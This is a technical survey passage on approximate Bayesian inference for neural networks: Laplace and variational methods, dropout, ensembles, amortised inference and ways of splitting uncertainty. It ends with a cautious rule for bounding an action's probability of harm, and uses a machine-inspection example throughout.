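The Laplace approximation in θ gives the component a 15% chance of an impossible negative failure rate and less than half the correct chance of a rate above 0.1. In the inspection example, where the loss is 1 for inspecting and 20 for a failure, its mean of 0.05 makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good, whereas the exact mean of 0.091 clearly favours inspection. Applying the approximation to the log-odds, log(θ / (1 − θ)), removes the negative rates but gives too high a chance of a rate above 0.1. The exact posterior gives the same answer in θ and in log-odds, so a large gap between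 the two Laplace answers is a sign that the Gaussian fits badly in at least one of them.

The third row uses a correction from Katsevich (2023), *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*. It multiplies the Gaussian density by one plus a cubic term, which comes from the third derivatives at the peak. The corrected density can be negative in places, which explains the −7%, but it recovers the mean and the upper tail well. The cubic term is antisymmetric about the peak, so it changes tail probabilities and means but not symmetric quantities. The Laplace estimate of p(D) is therefore good here without correction (0.00230 against an exact 0.00238). Daxberger and colleagues recommend that estimate for choosing the prior variance because it needs no validation data.

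Katsevich also shows that the error is in general of order d/√n for d parameters and n observations, and proves that in a logistic regression model it cannot be smaller than a constant times that. The number of observations must therefore be much larger than d² for the error to be small. A logistic regression on 512 features would need far more than 262,144 observations, and a network with 11.2 million parameters, such as ResNet-18, would need far more than 10¹⁴. The theorems assume a single dominant peak with positive curvature in every direction. A network with more weights than observations does not satisfy this, so the theorems give no guarantee for it.

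### Laplace approximations for networks

The immediate obstacle for a network is the size of H. If the network has 11.2 million weights, H has about 125 trillion entries, which take up 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Practitioners shrink it in several ways. The crudest keeps only the diagonal and ignores every correlation. The Kronecker-factored form, which *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) writes out layer by layer, ignores only correlations between layers. It approximates each layer's block by the product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this replaces 69 billion entries with about 524,000. The last-layer form treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. With 512 inputs, 10 outputs and an offset for each output, that leaves 5,130 parameters and a full matrix of 26 million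 entries, which an ordinary computer can invert.

The curvature H can also be negative in some directions, because training rarely ends at an exact peak. This would imply a negative variance, which is impossible, so H is usually replaced with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs, and for the usual losses it is never negative.

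This substitution exposed a puzzle. Draws from the resulting Gaussian often give networks that fit the training data badly, a failure that researchers call underfitting. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, pointed out that the Gauss–Newton matrix belongs to a different model, in which a straight-line approximation around θ* replaces the network:

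f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x) (θ − θ*)

J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. They argue that predictions should also come from the linearised model, since the Gaussian describes uncertainty about that model. The output for a new input is then Gaussian, and its variance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ can be computed without sampling. They found that predicting this way largely removes the underfitting.

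It is surprising that a further approximation improves the fit. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, explain it with a network of two weights, f(x) = w₁ × max(0, w₂x). Multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by it leaves the function unchanged, so (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same function. Suppose (1, 1) is the trained setting, with an output of 1 at x = 1. The linearised model's output does not change when w₁ rises and w₂ falls by the same amount, so the data do not constrain that direction, and the Gaussian is as wide there as the prior allows. A draw at (1.5, 0.5) still gives exactly 1 in the linearised model, but it gives 0.75 in the real network, because the settings that fit the data lie on a curve and the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that leaves it.

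A network with many more weights than observations has many such directions. Roy and colleagues found less underfitting when they added training data, which reduced the number of these directions. They also propose a sampler that takes many small steps and recomputes the geometry after each one. Linearised Laplace is the same procedure with a single step.

The strongest positive theorem about these Gaussians concerns inputs far from the training data. Networks of max(0, input) units, known as ReLU networks, become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves for two classes that a Gaussian over all the weights, or over only the last layer's, keeps the confidence below a fixed limit. The score that the network turns into a probability grows in proportion to the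 distance, but so does its standard deviation. An approximate formula divides the score by √(1 + (π/8) × variance), so the result levels off far from the data.

The limit on the Bayesian network's confidence can still be high. If at some input the score is 2 with standard deviation 1, the plain network is 88% confident and the Bayesian one 84%. At ten times the distance, the score is 20 with standard deviation 10. The plain network is then practically certain, while the Bayesian one is 96% confident and stays there as the input moves farther away. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on inputs that resemble the training data.

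### Variational inference and its objective

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Computing it directly would require p(D), but a rearrangement of Bayes' rule avoids that:

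ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

E_q denotes an average over q. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds the log evidence, log p(D). Since log p(D) does not depend on q, the q with the highest ELBO is the closest to the posterior. The middle expression consists of a reward for fitting the data and a penalty for departing from the prior, both of which a computer can evaluate.

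In a network, the usual choice of family is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight its own mean and standard deviation and assumes that all weights are independent. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number for each weight, multiply it by the weight's standard deviation and add the mean.
2. Run the resulting network on a minibatch and compute the log-likelihood, scaled up to the whole dataset.
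3. Subtract the KL divergence between q and the prior, which has a formula for Gaussians.
4. Move all the means and standard deviations a small step in the direction that raises the result.

The KL divergence used here is an average over q, so it penalizes q heavily for putting mass where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving something out. In the inspection example, a q that keeps A and B in their ratio of two to one and drops C has a divergence of only −log 0.9 = 0.105, although dropping C reverses the decision. If a posterior has two equal peaks far apart, covering just one gives a divergence of log 2 = 0.69, whereas a single Gaussian stretched over both would have a much larger divergence because it puts mass in the empty region between them. Variational inference with one Gaussian therefore tends to fit only one peak. This is harmless if the other peak is a copy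 with two units exchanged, but if it gives different predictions, the approximation loses them.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives two conditions that the best Gaussian satisfies when the family allows correlations. Averaged over q, the gradient of the log posterior is zero and the curvature of minus the log posterior equals the inverse covariance. Laplace uses the gradient and curvature only at the peak. Averaging helps in the component example, where the gradient in the log-odds is 2 − 22θ. The average rate under q must therefore be 2/22 = 0.091, which is exactly right, and the probability of a rate above 0.1 comes out at about 33% instead of Laplace's 44%. The method fails when the Gaussian is fitted to the rate itself. Every Gaussian puts some mass below zero, where the posterior has none, so the divergence is infinite.

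The same thesis describes a guarantee that does not depend on how close q is to the posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, and data drawn independently from one source, a PAC-Bayes bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ

average test loss ≤ (2/n) × [total training loss + KL(q ‖ prior) + log(2√n / δ)]

with the losses averaged over q. The bound holds for every q at once, including one that an optimiser found. Take 50,000 observations, an average training loss of 2%, a KL divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 24%, twelve times the training loss. The thesis concedes that even the best such bounds for networks are much weaker than an estimate from held-out data. They also limit the average loss of a network drawn from q and give no assurance that its stated uncertainty is right.

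### The errors of the mean-field family

When the posterior is Gaussian, the mean-field solution has a closed form. Its mean is exact, but its variance for each parameter is the variance that would remain if all the other parameters were known. For two parameters with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which gives less than half of the true standard deviation. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that a factorised Gaussian fitted in this way to a correlated one always underestimates the individual variances and the entropy, a measure of overall spread.

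Changing the objective used to fit the approximation changes which measure of uncertainty is wrong. Suppose two parameters each have a true variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, but the approximation treats them as independent. Giving each a variance of 1 would match the true variances but overstate the overall spread, while giving each a variance of 0.44 would match the overall spread but understate the individual variances. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves trade-offs of this kind in general, so a user has to decide which measure of uncertainty to get right.

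An approximation can underestimate the variances of the parameters and still overestimate the variance of some predictions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression. In the example with correlation 0.9, let the prediction for an input (x₁, x₂) be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The mean-field variance is 0.38 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the exact variance is 3.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The ratios of mean-field to exact variance, 0.1 and 1.9, average to 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds for the ratios along the principal axes of any Gaussian posterior.

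The mean-field approximation overestimates the variance on the inputs that users care about most. When every weight has the same prior variance, the exact posterior is narrowest in the direction in which the training inputs vary most, and the mean-field variance is too large in that direction. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is never below the exact one. If the prior variance in the example is 2, this average is 1.8 times the exact value. A cold posterior, which scales all the variances down, can correct the overestimate. Multiplying by 0.53 gives the right variance for (1, −1), but it makes the variance for (1, 1) nineteen times too small. A temperature tuned on familiar data can therefore make the model badly overconfident on unfamiliar data.

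Variational inference gets some quantities exactly right under conditions that do not require a Gaussian posterior. Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, prove two results for families such as the Gaussian, whose members are shifted and stretched copies of one symmetric curve:

- The approximation recovers the posterior mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point, so that p(μ + z) = p(μ − z) for every z. This holds even if the approximation assumes independent parameters or has the wrong tails.
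- It recovers all the correlations if the posterior also has elliptical contours, as a Gaussian does, and the family allows correlations.

For the solution to be unique, the log posterior must also be concave, and strictly concave in some region. Bayesian models come close to this symmetry when they have very few data, so that a symmetric prior dominates, or very many. In a logistic regression, variational inference matched the mean from long MCMC runs when there were no observations and when there were 128, but not when there were 4. The component with one failure in 20 trials is in the middle range, where the means may not match. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) derives both results from a more general theorem about symmetry.

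These guarantees do not extend to the full posterior of a neural network, which has many peaks. The posterior mean would be useless there anyway, because exchanging two units in a layer leaves the posterior unchanged. Every unit in a layer therefore has the same mean weights, and a network built from those means would have identical units within each layer.

### Dropout, and the gap between clusters of data

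Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at every step, usually to limit overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the switching on after training:

1. Train the network with dropout and a penalty on large weights.
2. For a new input, run the network S times, switching off a new random subset of units each time.
3. Average the S predictions and use their spread as the uncertainty.

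In the Bayesian reading, this is variational inference with an unusual family, in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all at their trained values or all zero. Foong, Burt and colleagues adopt this reading in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), but note that the training objective is not strictly an ELBO.

One defect of dropout is that the spread of its predictions does not depend on the amount of training data if the fitted weights and dropout probability stay the same, whereas the exact posterior narrows as data accumulate. Consider a model with a single weight that training sets to 2, and a dropout probability of 0.1. For the input 1, the prediction is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.6, whether the weight came from 20 observations or 20 million. Foong and colleagues cite an earlier observation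 that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

Their own theorems concern a region between two separated clusters of data, where a sensible model should be less certain than at the clusters. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they prove that neither common family can express this:

- Under Monte Carlo dropout, with no dropout on the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. Between two points it can never exceed the larger of the variances at those points.
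- Under a mean-field Gaussian, the variance between two points is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. This holds on lines through the origin, and on lines that cross at right angles a plane where one input is zero, for points closer to the origin or the plane than both ends.

If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, the variance between them is at most 0.01 with dropout and 0.02 with the mean-field Gaussian, however far apart they are. These limits apply to every member of each family, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot raise them. The mean-field limit also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussian weights, such as sampling from a diagonal Laplace approximation.

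In the proof for dropout, the network has one hidden layer, and its output is a weighted sum of the units' activations plus a constant. The output weights are independent, so the variance of the output is the sum of each squared activation times the variance of its weight, plus a constant. Each activation is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is convex. The variance is therefore convex too, and cannot be high between two points where it is low. A correct posterior would correlate the weights, and the correlations would add negative terms that allow the variance to rise between such points. In the mean-field case the first layer is also random, which adds a term that needs a separate bound.

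Greater depth removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, with two hidden layers, both families can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function over a bounded region. But training does not find those solutions. On a problem with two clusters, networks of several depths were often overconfident between the clusters by a factor of ten, compared with an exact calculation for an infinitely wide network. Even when training started from a mean-field solution with the right uncertainty, raising the ELBO led away from that solution. The objective therefore contributes to the overconfidence, as well as the family.

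The consequences appeared in an experiment that used the uncertainty to choose which data to label, on a 14-dimensional naval propulsion dataset. With exact inference for the infinitely wide network, choosing by uncertainty gave a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. With mean-field inference in a network with one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about the same as always predicting the average. The mean-field method chose no points from several clusters near the centre of the data, the kind of region where, by the theorem, its uncertainty is too small.

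### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the simplest method to describe:

1. Set up M networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights.
2. Train each one on all the data, in a different random order.
3. Average their predicted probabilities, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty about the parameters.

The training runs in an ensemble do not interact, so they can be done in parallel. The members can end at quite different peaks of the posterior, which no single Gaussian can cover, and the method does not impose a simple shape around any peak. It implicitly assumes that the settings where training ends are a fair sample of the plausible ones.

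The share of ensemble members that end at each setting depends on how many starting points lead there, which need not match the setting's posterior probability. If training ended equally often at A, B and C in the inspection example, a large ensemble would estimate a failure probability of (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.157, not 0.067. An engineer who faces a failure cost of 10, and so a threshold of 0.10, would then inspect the machine, although the Bayes act is to leave it alone. A small ensemble, like a small set of draws, can also miss C altogether.

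An ensemble captures none of the posterior uncertainty when the loss has a single minimum. For the component with one failure in 20 trials, every training run ends at a failure rate of 0.05, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty about the rate is zero, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.06. The success of ensembles in large networks therefore depends on the loss having many points where training can end.

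### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in work on running Bayesian networks on small processors, take the strict view that dropout and ensembles discard the formal foundations of variational inference and MCMC. Others have looked for a Bayesian interpretation. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) lists half a dozen attempts, which relate ensembles to, for example, the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent and lower bounds on p(D). Its own claim is that a modified ensemble, whose members repel each other during training, is Bayesian. In the component example, repulsion would keep the members from all converging to 0.05.

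*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a search over probability distributions instead of single parameter settings. This turns a problem with many local optima into a convex one and makes ensembles and variational methods different schemes within one theory. The theory also yields ensembles with interacting members that provably converge to a well-defined optimum. It does not show that an ordinary ensemble of independent members samples from the posterior.

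Jain and Bates (October 2025) give a frequentist account in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, asking which source of uncertainty an ensemble captures. They measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two members give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is due to disagreement. If both members gave 0.5, the mutual information would be zero.

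Their argument uses the bootstrap, which refits a model to many randomly reweighted versions of the dataset. They prove that the mutual information estimated from bootstrap fits approaches the Bayesian value as data accumulate. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part that comes from changing the data and a part that comes from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. An ensemble changes only the seed, so it captures only that second part. In their experiments on several deep learning tasks, the seed's part was larger, which they offer as the reason ensembles work.

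The theorem does not fully cover the experiments. The proof assumes that the model is correct, that the data identify its parameters, and that each fit finds the best parameters exactly. Under those conditions the seed makes no difference, so the ensemble's mutual information is zero even though the Bayesian value is not, as with the component. The seed matters in large networks because those conditions fail there, but then the proof no longer connects the bootstrap estimate to the posterior. The account explains that an ensemble measures how sensitive predictions are to arbitrary choices in training, but it does not prove that this sensitivity equals posterior uncertainty.

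Part of the dispute over whether ensembles are Bayesian is about the definition of "Bayesian". An ensemble resembles Bayesian inference in that it averages predictions over several parameter settings. If the term requires weights that follow from a stated prior and likelihood, an ordinary ensemble does not qualify, and only a comparison with a long sampling run can show how closely it approximates the posterior.

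### Amortised inference

Each of the methods so far starts again when the data change. Amortised inference pays for the computation once, by training a neural network to map any dataset to its posterior. The software library that *BayesFlow 2* describes is built around this procedure:

1. Draw a parameter setting from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that setting.
3. Repeat until there are many pairs of settings and datasets.
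4. Train a network q(θ | D) that takes in a dataset and outputs a distribution over settings, and reward it for the log probability it gives to the setting that really produced the dataset.
5. Feed in the real data and read off the posterior, or draws from it.

The method never evaluates the likelihood, so it also works for simulators whose likelihood nobody can write down. The component example shows why it works. Suppose we draw 21,000 failure rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulate 20 trials for each. Every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely under this prior, so about 1,000 of the simulations have exactly one failure. The rates in those simulations are draws from the exact posterior, and about 36% of them are above 0.1. A network trained on all 21,000 pairs of rate and count gets its best average log score by reporting that distribution when the count is one. With richer data, no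 two simulations produce the same dataset, so the network has to interpolate between similar ones.

The log score also avoids variational inference's characteristic error of dropping peaks of the posterior. The simulated settings come from the true posterior, so a network that gave no probability to a setting would receive an infinite penalty whenever that setting had produced the dataset. A network too simple to represent the posterior therefore tends to spread its probability too widely.

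The network can also predict the next outcome without estimating the parameters. If we simulate a 21st trial in each of the 1,000 cases with one failure, about 9.1% of those trials fail. A network trained to predict the 21st outcome from the first 20 learns this probability, which gives the posterior predictive distribution, without representing a failure rate. Researchers call these prior-data fitted networks. The approach is useful for neural network models because a distribution over millions of weights is far harder to output than a probability for the next observation. *BayesFlow 2* describes an extension that takes the width of the prior as an extra input, so a user can see how the answer depends on the prior without retraining the network.

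The guarantee is for an ideal network with unlimited simulations, and it is an average over the datasets that the model produces, so it offers little protection for an unusual dataset. Suppose the modeller believed that failure rates never exceed 0.2 and simulated accordingly, but the real component fails 15 times in 20. An MCMC run would put nearly all the posterior mass just below 0.2, and a user could recognise the conflict with the prior. The amortised network was trained on almost no such data, so its output depends on how it extrapolates. *BayesFlow 2* warns that the result may then not correspond to any Bayesian update, and its library can compare real data with the simulations to detect such a mismatch.

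## Theory of acting on a posterior: which uncertainty matters for which decision

Suppose the approximation has worked and the engineer has the exact weights for A, B and C. A single decision about one machine then depends only on the averaged failure probability of 0.067. The engineer cannot tell from that average whether to collect more records before deciding, or how a failure in this machine should change the estimate for the next one. Both depend on how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the setting, and researchers disagree about how to measure that part.

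### The entropy split

The usual method starts from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. An event with probability p has an entropy, in bits, of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the event is certain or impossible and 1 for a fair coin. The entropy of the posterior predictive distribution splits exactly into two terms:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy under each setting + mutual information

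The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the setting. Most researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty and call the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates measured the mutual information in ensembles. In the inspection example, the averaged probability of 0.067 has an entropy of 0.355 bits. The entropies under A, B and C are 0.141, 0.286 and 0.971 bits, and weighting them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.268. The remaining 0.087 bits are mutual information, so about a quarter of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

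*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al.) argues that the two terms, here 0.087 and 0.268 bits, only estimate how much entropy more data would remove and how much would remain, and often do so badly. Suppose further records reveal the setting. If it is A, the entropy falls by 0.213 bits, and if it is B, by 0.068. If it is C, the entropy rises by 0.616 bits, because a machine that fails 40% of the time is much harder to predict than one that seemed to fail 7% of the time. The weighted average of these changes is a fall of 0.087 bits, so under C the estimate has the wrong sign.

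The estimate also depends on beliefs formed from limited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on very simple models that allow exact inference and are guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data. With few observations, the mutual information could be far from the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, because a model trained on little data simulates future data poorly. The error shrank as the training set grew towards 1,000 observations. They also cite earlier experiments in which assuming that all the entropy would vanish would have been more accurate than using the mutual information.

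Mutual information is still useful in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next. Choosing examples by mutual information, a method called BALD, outperforms choosing those with the highest total entropy, even in cases where total entropy better predicts the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because active learning looks only a few examples ahead. They found that BALD estimated what the next observation would reveal about the parameters more accurately than how unlimited data would affect the predictions, although they do not claim that this holds in general.

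### Reducible by which data?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, contradicts the usual definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. The proof uses a hidden variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At every training input, the label is a fair coin toss independent of the variable. At one other input, which never appears in training, the label equals the variable. A prediction at that input has one bit of entropy, and knowing the variable would remove all of it, so the mutual information is one bit and all the uncertainty is measured as epistemic. By the definition, none of it is epistemic, because training examples reveal nothing about the variable, however many there are. A single label from the other input would remove the uncertainty completely.

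Young therefore divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The problem persists when the training data include a few useful examples. In a noisy version of the construction, if one training input in 10,000 is informative, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 5,000 examples. More of the same data can even increase the measured epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's examples, two explanations agreed over the training range but differed outside it, and the mutual information at a point outside that range rose by a quarter as the training set grew from 2 to 32 observations.

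Ensembles do not detect this kind of uncertainty reliably. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a version of the problem in which the epistemic term stayed at 0.53 bits throughout training. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, because every network learned the same correct average. In a linear model with more parameters than observations, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights instead. If these have twice the standard deviation of the prior, the ensemble's variance is four times the correct one. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases, so neither result fully applies to them, but neither gives a reason to expect their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty correctly.

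One reply is that practitioners only mean "reducible in principle, by some data". Young answers that this reading requires naming the source of the data, and working systems don't name it. Active-learning systems respond to a high epistemic score by sampling more from the same source, and researchers validate their estimators by showing that the score shrinks as the dataset grows.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that calling uncertainty "reducible" has no meaning until someone names the resource that would reduce it, which may be data, computation or a more flexible model. They trained a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary between two classes on data whose true boundary was curved. With more data, its uncertainty settled above that of the true process. The usual reading would attribute this excess to noise in the data, but a neural network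 with enough units did not have it. A flexible network trained on little data was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth.

The fleet of machines from the first section, whose model ignores load, shows the same problem. With unlimited records, the mutual information is zero, and all 0.307 bits of entropy count as aleatoric. Adding load to the model lowers the average entropy to 0.275 bits. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2026) argues more generally that when a method does not account for bias, it overstates aleatoric uncertainty and understates epistemic uncertainty.

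### The case for keeping the distinction

The defenders of the distinction reply that these are faults of particular formulas. Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 paper by Sale and co-workers that takes this position. A more practical defence is that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, built a procedure on this idea for cases such as medical diagnosis:

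1. Compute a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with a chosen probability, on average over patients.
2. If the set has one member, report it.
3. If it has several and the epistemic estimate is at least as large as the aleatoric one, label more training cases similar to this patient.
4. Otherwise, measure something new about the patient, such as a blood test in addition to the medical record.
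5. Retrain, and repeat until one diagnosis remains or there is nothing more to measure.

Hoarau and colleagues reject the view that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, since a blood test, for example, can reduce it. They keep the distinction because it indicates which kind of evidence to collect. The procedure compares the two estimates directly, so errors in them affect its choice. In the fleet example, a zero epistemic estimate would correctly lead the engineer to look for a new measurement, such as load. In Young's example, a high epistemic estimate would lead the user to collect more of the data that cannot help.

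*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty need separate correction. The method adjusts a trained ensemble with two constants, one for the members' confidence and one for their disagreement, both chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. On text classification tasks, it reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing corrections. An ensemble can therefore be overconfident in one respect and underconfident in the other, and a single correction cannot fix both. The result does not show that disagreement between members measures the uncertainty that more data would remove.

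### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from the decision and revives work in decision theory from the 1960s. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the Bayes act.

Without knowing the setting, the engineer's lowest expected loss is 1, the cost of the inspection. If the engineer knew the setting, the lowest expected loss would be 0.40 under A, from leaving the machine alone, and 1 under B or C. Weighting these losses by the settings' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.64, so knowing the setting is worth 0.36. The engineer should pay at most that amount for a test that identifies the setting. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information.

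This value depends on the stakes, whereas the mutual information is 0.087 bits in every row of the table.

| Cost of a failure | Best action now | Expected loss now | Expected loss with the setting known | Value of knowing the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leave alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10 | Leave alone | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 20 | Inspect | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | Inspect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

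When a failure costs 2, even C does not justify an inspection, and when it costs 200, even A does, so knowing the setting would not change the decision. Knowing the setting is most valuable, at about 0.50, when a failure costs about 15, because the two actions are then equally good given what the engineer already knows.

The same calculation applies to evidence that gives only partial information about the setting. Suppose the engineer can look up whether other machines with the same failure probability failed without an inspection. One record is expected to reveal 0.087 bits about the setting, but it is worth nothing when a failure costs 20. If the other machine failed, the engineer inspects. If it did not, the failure probability falls only to 0.054, which is still above the threshold of 0.05, so the engineer inspects anyway. Two records are worth 0.09, because two machines without a failure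 bring the probability down to 0.045. Ten records are worth 0.32, but an engineer who valued them one at a time would never start collecting them.

The entropy split is a special case of this approach. If the action is to state a probability and the loss is the log loss, the best action is to report the predictive distribution. Its expected loss is the entropy, which is 0.355 now and 0.268 with the setting known. With squared error, the uncertainty is the variance, which is 0.0625 now and 0.0500 with the setting known. Learning the setting would remove 24% of the uncertainty under log loss, 20% under squared error and 36% for the inspection. Different measures of uncertainty therefore suit different decisions, and the loss determines which one to use.

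This approach requires a loss, which can be hard to specify, as Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that serves many users has no single loss. The value of new data also depends on how those data will arise, which the engineer can only simulate with the current model. If the draws have missed C, the expected loss appears to be 0.60 whether the engineer leaves the machine alone or acts with the setting known, so the calculated value of information is zero. The engineer would then conclude that more evidence is worthless when it is most needed. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist that a model's own uncertainty is not enough to show whether to trust it, and that its predictions need checking against outside data.

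### Decisions in sequence and joint predictions

Heiss and colleagues compare a group of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis with a group who make confident diagnoses that contradict each other. Averaging the opinions gives the same probabilities in both groups, but the right response can differ.

Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands on the same side, but we don't know which side. Both have a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss, so the best decision about that toss alone is the same for either coin. Over two tosses, the fair coin gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25, while the fixed coin gives 0.5 to two heads, 0.5 to two tails and 0 to one of each.

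Suppose a player can bet on each of ten tosses, wins 1 for a correct call, loses 1.5 for a wrong one, and sees the result of a toss only by betting on it. A single bet loses 0.25 on average with either coin. With the fair coin, the player should never bet. With the fixed coin, the player should bet on the first toss anyway, learn the side and win 1 on each of the remaining nine, for an expected gain of 8.75. The first bet is worthwhile only because it gives information about later tosses. A method that reports only the probability for each toss cannot show this, even if those probabilities are accurate.

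The information is in the joint prediction, the probability of a whole set of outcomes together:

p(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, D) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, θ) p(y₂ | x₂, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The joint prediction uses the same θ for both outcomes before averaging over the posterior, so the two coins have different joint predictions even though their separate predictions agree. In the entropy split, the fair coin's one bit is all aleatoric and the fixed coin's is all epistemic, so the split reflects a real difference here. But a player who has the joint prediction and the payoffs can work out the best sequence of bets without either label.

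Joint predictions also matter when a decision depends on several outcomes at once. Suppose the engineer has ten machines with the same unknown setting, leaves them all alone and keeps two spares. The expected number of failures is 0.67 whether or not the failures are related. If the machines failed independently, each with probability 0.067, two spares would be too few 2.5% of the time. With a shared setting, the probability is 8.7%, because three or more failures are likely under C. To estimate this from posterior draws, the engineer must simulate all ten machines with the same draw, count the failures, and repeat with the next draw. Taking a new draw for each machine would give 2.5% again.

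### A cautious rule for avoiding harm

Averaging over the posterior can dilute a warning from an improbable hypothesis. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask when a system can guarantee that an action's true probability of harm is below some limit, although nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. The average opinion can be wrong if the right member is in the minority. The highest estimate of harm from any member cannot be too low, but it may come from an absurd theory. Their rule therefore takes the highest estimate among the plausible theories:

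1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any kept hypothesis gives the proposed action.
4. Reject the action if that probability exceeds the limit.

In the inspection example, let harm be the failure of a machine left alone. The rule always keeps A. B has 0.3 of the 0.9 posterior probability that A and B have together, or one third, and C has 0.1 of the total of 1.0, or one tenth. With α at 0.2, the rule keeps A and B and bounds the probability of harm at 0.05. With α at 0.05, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 0.40.

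If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the bound holds at every point in time with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works because data from the true hypothesis rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the weight never falls below that level, it stays above α. The combined weight in step 2 is at most 1, so the rule then keeps the true hypothesis, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true one. The lowest prior in the example is 0.2, for C, so a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.01. The argument does not require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees.

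Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations, which uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example, the products are 0.012, 0.015 and 0.040, so the rule selects C and again gives a bound of 0.40. This bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem does not give the amount required.

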